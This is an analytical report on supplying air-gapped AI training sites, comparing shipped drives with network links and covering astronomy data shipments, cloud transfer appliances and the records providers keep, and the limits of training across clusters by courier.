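effective bandwidth = 8 × 10^16 bits ÷ 231,000 seconds ≈ 346 Gbit/s

Leaving out the time spent copying data would give a shipping speed of about 460 Gbit/s, which is a third too high. Sending 10 PB over a 10 Gbit/s line at 80% use would take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

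Using 245.76 TB drives for the same shipment halves the number of drives to 41, which makes the parcel smaller but the delivery slower. Each drive takes 22.8 hours to fill, so the total time rises to 76 hours and the effective bandwidth falls to about 290 Gbit/s. Smaller drives load the same data faster because more of them write at once.

These speeds depend on having enough slots for the drives. If each end has a single server with eight free slots, the operator has to copy the 82 drives in 11 batches. Loading then takes 5.2 days and unloading 2.2 days. With the two-day journey, the whole delivery takes 9.5 days, and the effective bandwidth drops to 98 Gbit/s. A slow connection between the drives and the site's main storage also delays delivery. Through a single 100 Gbit/s port, unloading alone would take more than nine days.

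This limit affects tape most because tape drives are separate machines from the cartridges. With ten drives at each end, writing 250 cartridges would take 29 days and reading them another 29. Including the two-day journey, the effective bandwidth would be about 15 Gbit/s, not much faster than an ordinary 10 Gbit/s line.

However, training can start before unloading finishes. A run that reads 132 TB of text once over 90 days averages only 17 MB/s. Adding a million hours of video, as in the high case, raises that to about 170 MB/s, and one solid-state drive can read 40 times faster. An operator could put the delivered drives in the cluster's servers and train from them directly, or copy their data during the run. For most training sites, effective bandwidth therefore affects when the run can start but has little effect on its speed.

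### Where a network wins

For a smaller load, a network can be faster than shipping. Writing 100 TB to one Solidigm drive takes 9.3 hours and reading it back takes 4, so with a two-day journey the data is ready after about 61 hours, an effective bandwidth of 3.6 Gbit/s. A 10 Gbit/s line at 80% use would deliver it in 28 hours.

Shipping 10 PB takes only slightly longer than shipping 100 TB, because extra drives load in parallel and the journey is the same. Over a network line, 10 PB takes 100 times as long as 100 TB. At 80% use, a 10 Gbit/s line moves 1 GB every second, or about 230 TB in the 231,000 seconds it takes to copy and carry the drives. Shipping is faster only for larger amounts of data.

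| Line, at 80% use | 100 TB takes | 10 PB takes | Drives are faster above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 12 days | 3.2 years | 18 TB |
| 10 Gbit/s | 28 hours | 116 days | 230 TB |
| 100 Gbit/s | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 2.3 PB |
| 400 Gbit/s | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 9.3 PB |

The last column assumes a two-day journey and enough slots for every drive. If the sites are only two hours apart by road, copying takes almost all of the total time, and the 100 TB is ready to use after 15 hours, much sooner than over the 10 Gbit/s line.

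A network is usually at least as good for the quantities in the middle case. The 132 TB corpus takes about 37 hours over a 10 Gbit/s line, and finished weights of 2.1 TB take less than six hours even at 1 Gbit/s. An operator who has such a line and still ships drives must have another reason, such as keeping the site isolated, avoiding a record on the network, or obeying a rule about what may cross it. Speed is a convincing reason to ship drives only for video, a raw web archive, or a place with poor connections.

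A link could also be slower than the table suggests and still supply a large training run on text, since the data can arrive during training. Sending the 132 TB corpus over 90 days needs 136 Mbit/s, which a 170 Mbit/s line could carry at 80% use.

### What goes wrong

The simplest failure is a drive that doesn't work on arrival. Kioxia rates the LC9 at an average of 2.5 million operating hours per failure. Forty-one drives running for 76 hours total about 3,100 hours, so the chance that one fails is roughly one in 800. That rating applies to normal use in a server and does not cover a dropped case, a bent connector or a lost parcel, which are more likely on a journey.

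How much a lost drive matters depends on what was on it. One drive out of 82 holds 1.2% of the data, and a developer could probably train on the rest of a corpus without much harm. Losing 1.2% of a model's weights would be more serious, because the computation for each token normally passes through every layer. But the weights take up only a few terabytes, so it costs little to send several copies.

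A full second copy of a corpus doubles the cost of the drives. It costs less to add drives that hold parity, which is extra data calculated from the contents of the others. With two parity drives for every ten data drives, the recipient can rebuild the contents of any two drives that fail in the same group. The 82 data drives would need 18 parity drives, for a total of 100.

Some errors leave a drive working but change or lose part of its contents. To find them, the sender calculates a checksum for each file, a short number that depends on every byte in it, and the recipient recalculates it on arrival. A mismatch means the file has changed. Makers commonly rate data-center hard disks at no more than one unreadable sector (a block of up to a few thousand bytes) per 10^15 bits read. Ten petabytes is 80 times that many bits, so a recipient reading it from hard disks should be ready for up to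 80 unreadable sectors. The sender can also read every drive back before dispatch, which adds 4.9 hours to the worked example.

Encryption protects the data if someone steals the drives, provided that the key travels separately. The recipient can't read any of the data without the key, so a delayed or mistyped key delays access to all of it. If the drive has built-in encryption, as Kioxia offers on the LC9, the recipient also needs software that can unlock it.

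Differences in drive shape now cause a problem like the one Gray and colleagues had with connectors. Kioxia makes the LC9 in three shapes, and two of them, E3.S and E3.L, do not fit a 2.5-inch slot, so the sender has to know which servers the recipient owns. StorageReview notes that the growing variety of shapes is also a burden on server designers.

Solid-state drives also slowly lose data without power. Solidigm and Kioxia both rate theirs to keep data for three months, and Solidigm's figure is for storage at 40°C. Such ratings normally describe a drive near the end of its working life, so a new drive stored somewhere cool should keep its data longer, but half a year in a warehouse still exceeds the rating.

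Correcting any of these faults requires another shipment. Over a network, the receiving computer can have a damaged packet resent within a second. An air-gapped site has to send someone out with a list of missing files, and replacements sent by two-day courier arrive at least two days later.

### Petabytes from the Event Horizon Telescope

The best-documented shipments on this scale come from astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope, which in 2019 published the first image of a black hole, at the center of the galaxy M87, is a group of radio telescopes around the world that observe the same object at the same moment. A computer called a correlator has to combine the raw signals from all the telescopes, so the data must be brought to one place. According to *Coloring Black Holes* (2026), the data were too large to send over the internet in a reasonable time, so the astronomers flew them on disks.

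*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. II. Array and Instrumentation* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) reports that a fully equipped telescope records 64 Gbit/s onto 128 hard disks at once. The disks held 6 to 10 TB each, about 1 PB in total, which is enough for a campaign of about six days at a telescope on the edge of the network. Telescopes in the middle take part in more of the observations and need about 2 PB. With the later additions to the network, a full campaign would need about 15 PB of storage.

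The disks were shipped because sending the data over a network would have taken too long. The Spanish telescope, for example, has had a 1 Gbit/s fibre connection since October 2018, which would take 93 days to send a petabyte at full speed.

*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. III. Data Processing and Calibration* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) reports that eight telescopes recorded at 32 Gbit/s, half the full rate, in the April 2017 campaign that produced the M87 image. Dan Marrone, a University of Arizona astronomer who worked on the data storage, told reporters that the data totaled 5 PB, or more than half a ton of hard drives, according to Inverse. He told Science Node that this covered about eight sources and that M87 probably accounted for most of a petabyte. Today 5 PB would fit on 41 of the 122.88 TB drives, which would weigh about 7 kg in total.

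The astronomers split the data by radio frequency, sending half to the Haystack Observatory in Massachusetts and half to the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy in Bonn. Reading was a bottleneck there too. Each playback unit reads at up to 16 Gbit/s, and a correlator needs one unit per telescope because it compares the signals side by side. If the telescopes recorded equal amounts, eight units would take about 43 hours to read one site's 2.5 PB once, and the full processing needs several passes.

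The collaboration reports no disk failures in more than 10,000 hours of recording in 2017, at altitudes of up to 5,100 meters. It used sealed, helium-filled disks because ordinary ones do not work reliably in thin air. This is good evidence that the sealed disks work at high altitude, but weak evidence of their general reliability, since 10,000 hours spread over hundreds of disks is only about a day each. The figure also covers recording, not transport.

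The South Pole was the slowest case by far. The disks recorded in April waited through the winter because the station has no flights from February to October. They left in early November and travelled by air, sea and land through McMurdo Station on the Antarctic coast, New Zealand and California, according to the Event Horizon Telescope's *EHT Status Update, December 15 2017* (2017). They reached Haystack on 13 December, eight months after the last observation.

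At half the full recording rate, the South Pole telescope would have filled roughly half a petabyte of disks. Delivering them over eight months gives an effective bandwidth of about 190 Mbit/s, slower than many home internet connections. The delay mattered for the black hole at the center of the Milky Way, for which the collaboration's astronomers consider the South Pole observations essential. The M87 image did not depend on this delivery, because M87 is never above the horizon at the South Pole.

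Mistakes may also go unnoticed until after the drives arrive. At one telescope in Chile, a badly configured recorder left many gaps in the 2017 data, which the collaboration found only during analysis. Telescopes with fast connections can send a sample of 10 to 30 seconds ahead over the internet to check that everything works. A site with no link would have to rely on tests done before the drives leave.

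*Studying Black Holes on Horizon Scales with VLBI Ground Arrays* (2019), a paper on the future of the Event Horizon Telescope, calls the disadvantages of shipping disks severe. The disks are expensive and take so long to back up that there is a "very real risk of data loss in shipment". The paper suggests sending the data by laser instead, at several terabits per second. But *Reference Array and Design Consideration for the next-generation Event Horizon Telescope* (2023) says the project might keep storing and moving its bulk data on hard disks for some time, even if the telescopes first record onto solid-state drives.

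### IceCube's yearly disks

IceCube, a neutrino detector buried in the ice at the South Pole, collects about 1 TB of raw data a day, according to *Observation of Cosmic-Ray Anisotropy in the Southern Hemisphere* (2024). Its satellite link can carry about 100 GB a day, according to *Sterile Neutrino Searches at the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2020), so one year of raw data would take about ten years to send.

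Computers at the Pole pick out the interesting events and send them by satellite within the daily allowance. For studies that need every event, the scientists calculate the main results on site and send only those, about 3 GB a day. The complete recordings stay on disks until planes can carry them north, once a year.

IceCube archived its data on tape until 2015, then switched to disks. According to *The IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2016), it saves two copies of everything, which guards against the loss that worried the black hole astronomers. At 1 TB a day, a year of recordings is 365 TB, or 730 TB with the second copy. One copy averages about 93 Mbit/s over the year, ten times the satellite link's rate.

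## Could AWS Snowball or Snowmobile supply a closed site?

Snowball could deliver a text corpus to an air-gapped site, but only to a customer of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and only from AWS's own cloud. Snowmobile would not have helped, because AWS offered it for moving data into the cloud. AWS has since withdrawn Snowmobile and will end support for Snowball in its commercial regions on December 31, 2026. Microsoft and Google still lend similar devices. These services are good evidence that companies can routinely ship hundreds of terabytes, but a state with a covert site would have little use for them because the provider knows the customer, the address and the dates.

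### A Snowball job from order to erasure

A Snowball is a rugged storage computer that AWS lends to customers for copying data into or out of its cloud. AWS says the current storage model holds 210 TB and copies at up to 1.5 GB/s, so filling one takes at least 39 hours.

The customer orders a device through the AWS console, the website for managing an account. They provide a delivery address and choose the "bucket", a container for files in Amazon's S3 storage service, that the data will go to or come from. AWS warns that preparing a device can take up to four weeks. In an export job, which moves data out of the cloud, AWS also copies the customer's files onto the device before sending it. A regional carrier then delivers the device within a few days, and the customer can track the shipment. The device's case serves as its shipping container, so it arrives without a box.

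Staff at the site connect the device to power and the local network. It stays locked until they supply an encrypted manifest file and the 29-character code that decrypts it. AWS recommends storing the two separately, so that someone who finds one still can't unlock the device. Someone needs an internet connection to get both from the online console, but the device itself needs only the local network.

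When copying is done, staff switch off the device and close its doors. A return label appears on an electronic-paper screen on the case, and the carrier returns the device to AWS. In an import job, which moves data into the cloud, AWS then copies the files to the customer's bucket and verifies them. AWS says this takes about as long as the customer took to load the device. After either kind of job, AWS erases the device to a standard set by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

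Supplying an air-gapped site would require an export job, which AWS splits into parts of up to 210 TB, each on its own device. The 132 TB corpus in the middle case fits on one device, and staff could copy it off in about 24 hours. With four weeks of preparation and a few days of shipping, the corpus could take about five weeks to arrive, while a 10 Gbit/s line would deliver it in 37 hours. The high case, 1.3 PB, would need seven devices.

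Getting the finished weights out would require an import job, which would put them in the customer's storage at AWS. This route suits an operator who wants to run the model in that cloud, but it does not carry data from one private building to another.

### The 100 PB truck

AWS announced Snowmobile in November 2016. It was a 45-foot shipping container, pulled by a semi-trailer truck, that held up to 100 PB on hard disks. According to DCD, a trade publication on data centers, the container parked next to the customer's building and took in data at up to 1 Tbit/s through several 40 Gbit/s connections, though reaching the full rate would take 25 of them. At that rate, filling the container took at least nine days, and AWS said about ten. The truck then drove to an AWS facility, where AWS copied the data into its cloud.

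The container drew about 350 kW, roughly what 300 American homes use on average, and AWS could supply a generator if the customer had no spare capacity. The price was $0.005 per gigabyte per month, or $500,000 a month for 100 million gigabytes, before other costs.

AWS (2016) listed GPS tracking, alarm monitoring, round-the-clock video surveillance and an optional escort vehicle for the Snowmobile truck. The container also kept a cellular or satellite connection to AWS during the trip, so AWS could locate it at any time.

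Snowmobile's first customer was DigitalGlobe, a satellite company that later became part of Maxar, according to Amazon's *DigitalGlobe Goes All-In on AWS* (2017). DigitalGlobe used the truck to move its archive of about 100 PB of satellite images.

Filling a 100 PB Snowmobile in ten days requires the customer's own storage to supply about 116 GB/s, and a tape archive may fall far short of that. Maxar's *DigitalGlobe moves to the cloud with AWS Snowmobile* describes a main tape library with 12,000 slots and 60 LTO-5 drives. Each drive reads at about 140 MB/s, so all 60 together deliver 8.4 GB/s and would take about 138 days to read 100 PB. DigitalGlobe may have had part of the archive on faster storage. The advertised speed may also have been optimistic, because slides from AWS (2019) give lower figures of 90 PB and up to 500 Gbit/s. At that rate a full load takes 17 days.

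If loading and unloading took ten days each and the trip took two, the effective bandwidth was about 420 Gbit/s. That is about a fifth more than the 346 Gbit/s calculated earlier for the 10 PB courier delivery, which needs 82 solid-state drives and no truck.

Storage has become so much denser since 2016 that the truck is no longer necessary. One hundred petabytes now fits on 814 drives of 122.88 TB (100,000 ÷ 122.88 = 813.8), which weigh about 135 kg without packaging and could be carried in a van. At the retail price quoted earlier, if it is in US dollars, the drives cost about $47 million, while a month with a full Snowmobile cost $500,000. Renting made sense for a customer who had to move an archive once, but the operator of a training site could keep the drives as its storage.

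No corpus described earlier comes close to filling a Snowmobile. The 20 million hours of raw video that Nvidia collected for Cosmos would take up about a fifth of its capacity at a modest bit rate, and the 132 TB of text in the middle case about a thousandth.

### Why customers went back to the network

By March 2024 AWS had quietly removed Snowmobile from its website, and it confirmed to reporters that it no longer offered the service. A spokesperson told DCD that customers had to arrange power, cooling, networking, parking and security for the truck, and that they were choosing newer technologies such as DataSync, AWS's software for copying files over a network.

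An archive also has to move only once. Heise's *Moving 100 petabytes to the cloud by truck* suggests that a single trip was probably enough for many customers. According to the same article, Maxar has uploaded its new images over the internet since its move, and a spokesperson called the truck "the ideal solution for that moment".

Snowball lost ground to network transfer for similar reasons. AWS says customers can move 2 PB a month with the 210 TB devices, an average of about 6.2 Gbit/s. It also says a single DataSync task can fill a 10 Gbit/s line, which at 80% use carries 2.6 PB a month. DataSync compresses the data, sends only changed files and recovers automatically when the connection drops. A customer with such a line can therefore move data at least as fast without waiting weeks for a device. AWS says its customers "strongly prefer" to move data online, and it now recommends a Snowball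 only for the "rare situations" of limited bandwidth or intermittent connections.

AWS has an interest in presenting the end of a product as progress, but the arithmetic supports its account. Google Cloud's *Transfer Appliance* promotes Google's own shipping service by comparing it with a 100 Mbit/s line, which would take about nine months to move 300 TB. Google estimates that receiving and filling the appliance takes up to 25 days and that the data is usually ready within another ten business days, for a total of up to about 39 days. A 1 Gbit/s line at 80% use would deliver 300 TB in 35 days.

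Ordinary customers' reasons for giving up on shipping do not apply to an air-gapped site, which has no outside network connection to use instead. The decline of these services is therefore weak evidence about whether such a site could rely on drives. It does mean that bulk shipment is becoming unusual among businesses with good connections, which could make a large shipment stand out more.

### What is still on offer

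AWS wound Snowball down in stages. In November 2024, it stopped taking orders for older Snowball models and for Snowcone, a smaller device that held 8 TB (DCD, 2024). On October 7, 2025, AWS announced that Snowball would close to new customers on November 7, and its list of services closing this way included both remaining models (AWS, 2025). Existing customers could continue using the service.

AWS will end support for these devices in every commercial region on December 31, 2026, and customers will be unable to open the console for them after that date. AWS makes an exception for customers in GovCloud and ADC regions who already have active jobs. GovCloud is AWS's separate set of US regions for government work. ADC stands for Amazon Dedicated Cloud, whose team builds tools on air-gapped networks for the US intelligence community, according to Amazon's *Security on a global scale*. Some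 of the last Snowball users will therefore be organisations that deliberately keep their computers off public networks.

AWS suggests that everyone else who wants to bring data in person use its Data Transfer Terminals or partner companies such as Seagate. A terminal is a room in a data center where customers plug in their own drives. AWS added six in February (AWS, 2026) and now lists ten, in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia. The customer reserves a time through the console, shows government-issued photo ID at the security desk and connects to one of at least two 100 Gbit/s fibre cables. Uploading the 132 TB corpus over one cable at full speed would take about 2.9 hours. When the first terminals opened, the price was up to $500 an hour, according to ITPro's *AWS opens physical sites for fast data uploads*. The terminals are for uploading to AWS, so they would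 not supply a closed site.

Microsoft's Azure Data Box is the closest replacement for Snowball, because it also carries data both into and out of the cloud. It comes in 120 TB and 525 TB versions, and both copy at about 7 GB/s. Microsoft says it takes one or two business days to prepare a device and two or three more to deliver it. Exports take longer because the data must be loaded first. Microsoft charges no service or shipping fee if the customer returns the device on time, but it does charge for data leaving its cloud. For small jobs, it sends up to five 7 TB solid-state drives.

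Google's Transfer Appliance holds 40 TB or 300 TB and is meant for existing Google Cloud customers in certain countries, including the United States, Japan, India and the members of the European Union. Google Cloud's *Specifications* lists about three weeks for the whole cycle, less than Google's estimate for a full 300 TB. Google describes the appliance only as a way to bring data into its cloud.

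| Service | Capacity of one device | Shortest time to fill one | Needed for 1.3 PB | Direction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Snowball Edge | 210 TB | 39 hours | 7 | Into and out of the cloud | Existing customers only; commercial support ends December 31 |
| AWS Snowmobile | 100 PB | About 9 days | 1 | Into the cloud | Withdrawn by March 2024 |
| Azure Data Box 120 | 120 TB | 4.8 hours | 11 | Into and out of the cloud | Available |
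| Azure Data Box 525 | 525 TB | 21 hours | 3 | Into and out of the cloud | Available |
| Google Transfer Appliance, large model | 300 TB | 6.7 hours, if its 100 Gbit/s port is full | 5 | Into the cloud | Available to existing customers |

### What the provider knows

A cloud provider that lends a device has to know where it is, so it keeps a record of every job. According to AWS's *Understanding Snowball Edge jobs*, the record includes the delivery address, the order date, the device's type and capacity, the account permissions used and the buckets involved. Each job also has a 39-character identifier that appears on the shipping label. AWS says its software logs the device's progress, including the journey to the customer, the time on the customer's premises, the return trip and a stop at an AWS sorting facility. The carrier keeps its own tracking record of the same journeys.

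Microsoft keeps similar records. It tracks Data Boxes through the scans of carriers such as UPS, FedEx and DHL, keeps chain-of-custody logs, and offers GPS tracking in the United States and the EU to customers who request it before ordering. Microsoft's *What is Azure Data Box?* says the company does not ship the device across "commerce boundaries". A customer in India who wants data in an American region returns the box to an Indian data center, and Microsoft sends the contents over its own network. Because the device never passes through customs, a foreign verifier would have to rely on Microsoft's records instead of border records.

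The providers also protect the devices against tampering. Microsoft puts tamper-evident stickers and an intrusion detector on the Data Box, and Google puts a tamper-evident tag on the shipping case and checks remotely that nobody has altered the appliance's software. These measures can reveal that someone opened or changed a device on the way, but not what the customer put on it.

The provider encrypts the data on the device, and Microsoft says that only the customer holds the passkey and that its own staff cannot read the contents. An investigator with the job record would learn that a 210 TB device spent nine days at a certain address, which limits how much data could have gone in, but not whether the files were a training corpus or a bank's backups. Account names and buckets might help identify the files, since an export job has to draw on data that the customer already stores in the cloud.

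For a declared site, these records could give inspectors a second account of deliveries, kept by a company other than the site's operator. A state hiding a site would want to avoid creating them. If it used a foreign provider, it would have to give the building's address to a company outside its control. It could order a domestic provider to keep quiet, but that provider would add little, because the state can buy the same drives and send them with its own official couriers.

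When the provider works for the state's own classified agencies, a device's records may be as complete as those of any commercial job, but a foreign inspector could see them only if the government agreed to release them. Microsoft lists moving data out of the US Secret and Top Secret clouds as one use of the Data Box. According to AWS's *Top Secret Cloud*, US citizens with security clearances run AWS's equivalent of those clouds. Customers reach it over dedicated network connections, so it has wide-area links even though it is isolated from the internet.

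## Can a training site do without any outside link?

A site can train a language model with no outside link if the developer prepares the data elsewhere and accepts slower work in the later stages. Pretraining needs one large delivery, but fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and testing need repeated small ones, and a model can't learn to use the live web at such a site. Two distant clusters could not realistically train one model together by courier, because the known methods for long-distance training have the clusters exchange results many times a day.

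### What each stage needs from outside

Preparing the corpus depends on the internet more than any other stage, but a developer can do all of it elsewhere, including testing different data mixtures on small models. A closed site can't easily get more data later, so it makes sense to finish this work before the drives leave. The engineers who took 80 TB to Malaysia reportedly spent eight weeks on preparation.

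Some developers have to prepare the data inside the site because the data is secret. *Customizing a Large Language Model for VHDL Design of High-Performance Microprocessors* (2025) describes engineers who built a model to help design processors. The model was useful only if it had learned from confidential data, so they could not develop it outside and carry it in. They worked in a private network within IBM's cloud, which is not an air gap, but an intelligence agency that wanted to train on classified documents would face the same constraint.

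Pretraining reads the corpus from storage in the building and needs nothing from outside while the equipment works, but on a large cluster something is usually broken. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) simulates a cluster whose chips each fail once a year on average. With 150,000 chips, that is a failure about every three and a half minutes. The simulated cluster did useful work 72% of the time without software to drop failed machines and carry on, and 88% of the time with it. Such software runs on site without an outside link, and the operator can keep spare parts there.

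Fine-tuning needs more contact with the outside. The worked examples are small enough to ship with the corpus (the K2 Team's 330 billion tokens would take about 1.3 TB), but developers also have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to prefer the better ones. The text of 100,000 pairs of 1,000-token answers takes up 800 MB. If a courier takes two days in each direction, each round of rating takes at least four days longer than it would over a network, so ten rounds would add at least 40 days. An operator could avoid the delay by bringing the raters to the site or by having another model do some of the rating.

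A site doing reinforcement learning needs the tasks, the environments in which the model attempts them and the software that scores the attempts. Coding and mathematics suit a closed site because the scorer is a program that runs near the model. Developers sometimes cut off such work from the network even when they don't have to. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the development of a language model, describes a separate cluster for testing agents that write and run code, whose machines can't reach the internet or the developer's internal systems.

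Web tasks are much harder to run without an outside link. An operator can bring in saved pages and a search index for a model to practise searching and reading. But a saved page can't accept a booking or react to a wrong password, and its contents don't update between deliveries. Engineers can build imitation websites that respond, though a model trained on those may do worse on real ones.

Most tests are files of questions, which can arrive with the corpus. Outside testers have to come to the building or be sent a copy of the weights. Releasing the model then takes a single trip, since even the largest model in the earlier estimates is only 5.6 TB.

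| Stage | What comes in | How often | Main difficulty at a closed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Web pages and datasets | Continually | The developer has to finish it elsewhere |
| Pretraining | The corpus, from 22 to 1,300 TB | Once | Faults that need the maker's help |
| Fine-tuning | Examples and human ratings | Every round | Days of delay in each round |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, scoring software, environments | Whenever the tasks change | Tasks on the live web |
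| Testing | Test questions, outside testers | Every version | Testers have to visit |
| Release | Nothing (the weights go out) | Once per version | Little |

### How closed sites bring in software

Every stage also needs software, and most machine-learning tools are designed to be used with an internet connection. *Air gapped vs connected ML environments*, a page by Zerve, which sells data-science software, describes how engineers usually install packages from public software libraries such as PyPI or Conda, download models from Hugging Face and send experiment results to a cloud logging service. A closed site needs an on-site replacement for each of these.

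The usual replacement for a public software library is a mirror, a copy that staff download outside, carry in and install on an internal server. Engineers then fetch packages from that server much as they would from the internet. Connected sites also keep local copies to save money. *Thomson* describes a store of frequently used files inside the training cluster, kept there so that the cloud provider doesn't charge for sending the same files again.

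A mirror is only as up to date as its last delivery. TrueFoundry's *Air gapped AI deploying enterprise LLMs in highly regulated industries*, also a vendor's page, says updates arrive on signed physical media monthly to quarterly. (A digital signature lets the recipient check who issued the files and that nobody has changed them.) At that rate, a 90-day run would receive one to three updates. This is a general description, not a record of any particular site, but the pace is plausible for organisations that check everything they bring in.

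The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for an isolated AI developer. It sets out how a company could protect its models from the best-resourced state intelligence services, a level of protection called Security Level 5. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit it was written for, wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although contributors don't necessarily endorse the draft. It describes requirements for future sites, so it is better evidence of what specialists consider necessary than of what works.

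Under the draft, everything from outside first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software there scans for hidden attacks, such as training text written to plant a flaw in the model. Data that passes can move to the internal network. Anything the software flags as suspicious or can't process stays in quarantine until a person clears or rejects it. These rules cover training data, test questions, code, configuration files, images, audio and video.

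Human review of a whole corpus would be very slow. If the software flagged one token in a thousand of a 33-trillion-token corpus, reviewers would have to read 33 billion tokens, or about 25 billion words. At 250 words a minute, that would take one person more than 800 years of full-time work. Thiergart and colleagues allow reviewers to check a sample, and they acknowledge that today's detectors can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. In practice, a site would have to trust most of its corpus.

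The draft has a stricter rule for code that handles the weights. It puts the weights in an isolated part of the network called a weight enclave, whose machines run only software that staff have tested, signed and placed on an approved list. Engineers can't write and run code interactively there, but they can try out unreviewed code on confined machines in the rest of the internal network.

Some isolated networks use a data diode, a device that lets data through in one direction only. A simple kind is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. A diode that points inward can deliver updates without letting the weights out, and one that points outward can send temperature readings or fault reports without letting an attacker in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues quote and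 build on, includes one-way hardware among the ways to control flows between networks. A diode connected to an outside network is still a wide-area link, with a cable that crosses the site's boundary and that an investigator could find.

On an isolated government cloud such as AWS's Top Secret Cloud, the provider's staff do much of this work, but someone still has to bring each new release into the closed network and check it.

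### What isolation costs

There seem to be no published measurements of how much isolation slows a developer down. The available evidence comes from the rules designers write, the help operators say they needed, and arithmetic. It suggests that isolation would delay most stages by days or weeks, which a state that badly wanted a model could accept.

If a training site has no outside link, its staff have to work there. Thiergart and colleagues propose having at least two people with the highest clearance present in the protected area, and banning wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing there. Yet their draft lets a developer connect several data centers and offices, including one in a city such as San Francisco, over encrypted lines. They call this network air-gapped because it has no connection to outside networks, but it isn't air-gapped in the strict sense used here,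 because each building has a wide-area link. Although these specialists were designing against the most capable attackers, they evidently thought researchers needed to reach the cluster from elsewhere.

Engineers would also lose any AI coding assistant that runs in someone else's cloud. An AI developer can make up for this better than most organisations, because it can run its own models on the internal network.

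Mistakes in the data take longer to correct without a link, but the delay may not matter much, because the run can continue on the rest of the data. If 5% of a 132 TB corpus were corrupt, a 10 Gbit/s line would deliver the replacement in under two hours, while a courier would take two days and screening would take even longer. The operator can also bring in more text than it expects to use, since twice the corpus would fit on three of the 122.88 TB drives. Engineers could then change the mixture halfway through, as the K2 Team did, provided they had chosen the right extra data beforehand.

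Losing remote support from the makers of the equipment is a more serious problem. Nvidia reports from a run on about 6,000 of its processors that failures typically show up as sudden interruptions or severe slowdowns, whether the cause is the hardware, the infrastructure or the software. Tracing the cause can take people who know each part well. Imbue's *70B infrastructure* describes how a small company trained a 70-billion-parameter model on its own cluster. It thanks five people at Voltage Park, the company's provider, and says the cluster could not have been set up without them. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026), who supported a very large training run at Microsoft, also describes such runs as painful to operate.

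None of these accounts measures the effect of losing outside help, but it can be estimated. If five faults each stopped a 90-day run for two days while a specialist travelled to the site, the run would take about 11% longer. A declared site could arrange such visits, which the draft standard allows if the visitor is escorted at all times and everything they do is logged. A covert site could not ask the chip maker for help without revealing that the cluster exists, so its operator would have to train its own specialists or do without them.

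A site with no outside link cannot train agents on the live web. That matters little for a model meant to help with code, mathematics or weapons design, but a good deal for an assistant that books travel. The operator could do that part of the assistant's training at a connected site, but would have to send the weights there.

### Could couriers join two clusters into one run?

A developer might split a training run between sites so that each can be smaller and draw less power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explores a 10-gigawatt run spread over data centers near 23 existing gas power plants and connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Two air-gapped sites would have to exchange data on shipped drives instead.

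Ordinary training isn't possible without an outside link, because all the chips have to share results at every step, and even a slow network can't keep up with that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that at a typical upload speed of about 60 Mbit/s, a model could have only about 600 million parameters if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes.

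Researchers have therefore developed methods that exchange results less often. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each cluster, or "learner", begins with the same weights, θ. It then trains alone on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps and ends with slightly different weights, θ₁ for the first learner, θ₂ for the second and so on. For two learners, the software averages the changes:

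Δ = ½ × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂)]

and updates the shared weights:

new θ = θ − η × Δ

Here η sets how far to move. With η = 1, the new weights are the average of θ₁ and θ₂. DiLoCo also gives the update momentum, keeping part of the direction from earlier exchanges. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports that this greatly improves the model compared with plain averaging. Both learners then continue from the new θ.

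The method works less well if the learners go too long without an exchange, because each one drifts towards a different set of weights. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports that the changes from different learners point in almost unrelated directions. The average of two such changes of equal length is only about 0.71 times as long as each one (1 ÷ √2), so part of each learner's movement cancels out. The further the learners drift apart, the less likely the average of their weights is to be a good model.

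Couriers have to carry one copy of the changes in each direction. For the model in the middle case, each copy is 2.1 TB, which one solid-state drive can write in 12 minutes. The data is easy to carry, but the number of training steps between deliveries is a problem.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) estimates that a training step takes 26 seconds for Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters and 20 seconds for DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. At those speeds, a cluster would complete between 3,300 and 4,300 steps a day. The K2 Team's largest run had 450,000 steps, so one exchange a day for 90 days would mean a similar number, 5,000 steps, between exchanges.

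The intervals researchers use are much shorter. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives 100 steps as an example for DiLoCo. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each learner sends one twenty-fourth of the model at every step, so it sends the whole model every 24 steps. The 2025 scaling study tried intervals of up to 300 steps, and the original 2023 DiLoCo work used 500 on much smaller models. The table converts these intervals to time, using the estimates of 20 and 26 seconds a step.

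| Method | Steps between exchanges | Time between exchanges | Exchanges in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 20 to 26 seconds | 300,000 to 390,000 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 24 | 8 to 10 minutes | 12,500 to 16,200 |
| DiLoCo, typical example | 100 | 33 to 43 minutes | 3,000 to 3,900 |
| Longest interval in the 2025 scaling study | 300 | 1.7 to 2.2 hours | 1,000 to 1,300 |
| Original DiLoCo, small models | 500 | 2.8 to 3.6 hours | 600 to 780 |
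| Daily courier | 3,300 to 4,300 | 24 hours | 90 |

With a daily courier, the learners would train for 11 to 14 times as many steps without synchronizing as in the longest interval in the scaling study, and roughly seven to nine times as many as in the original work. If the operator kept to 300 steps and had both clusters wait for the next delivery, each would compute for only about two hours a day. Together they would do less than a fifth of the work of one cluster running continuously.

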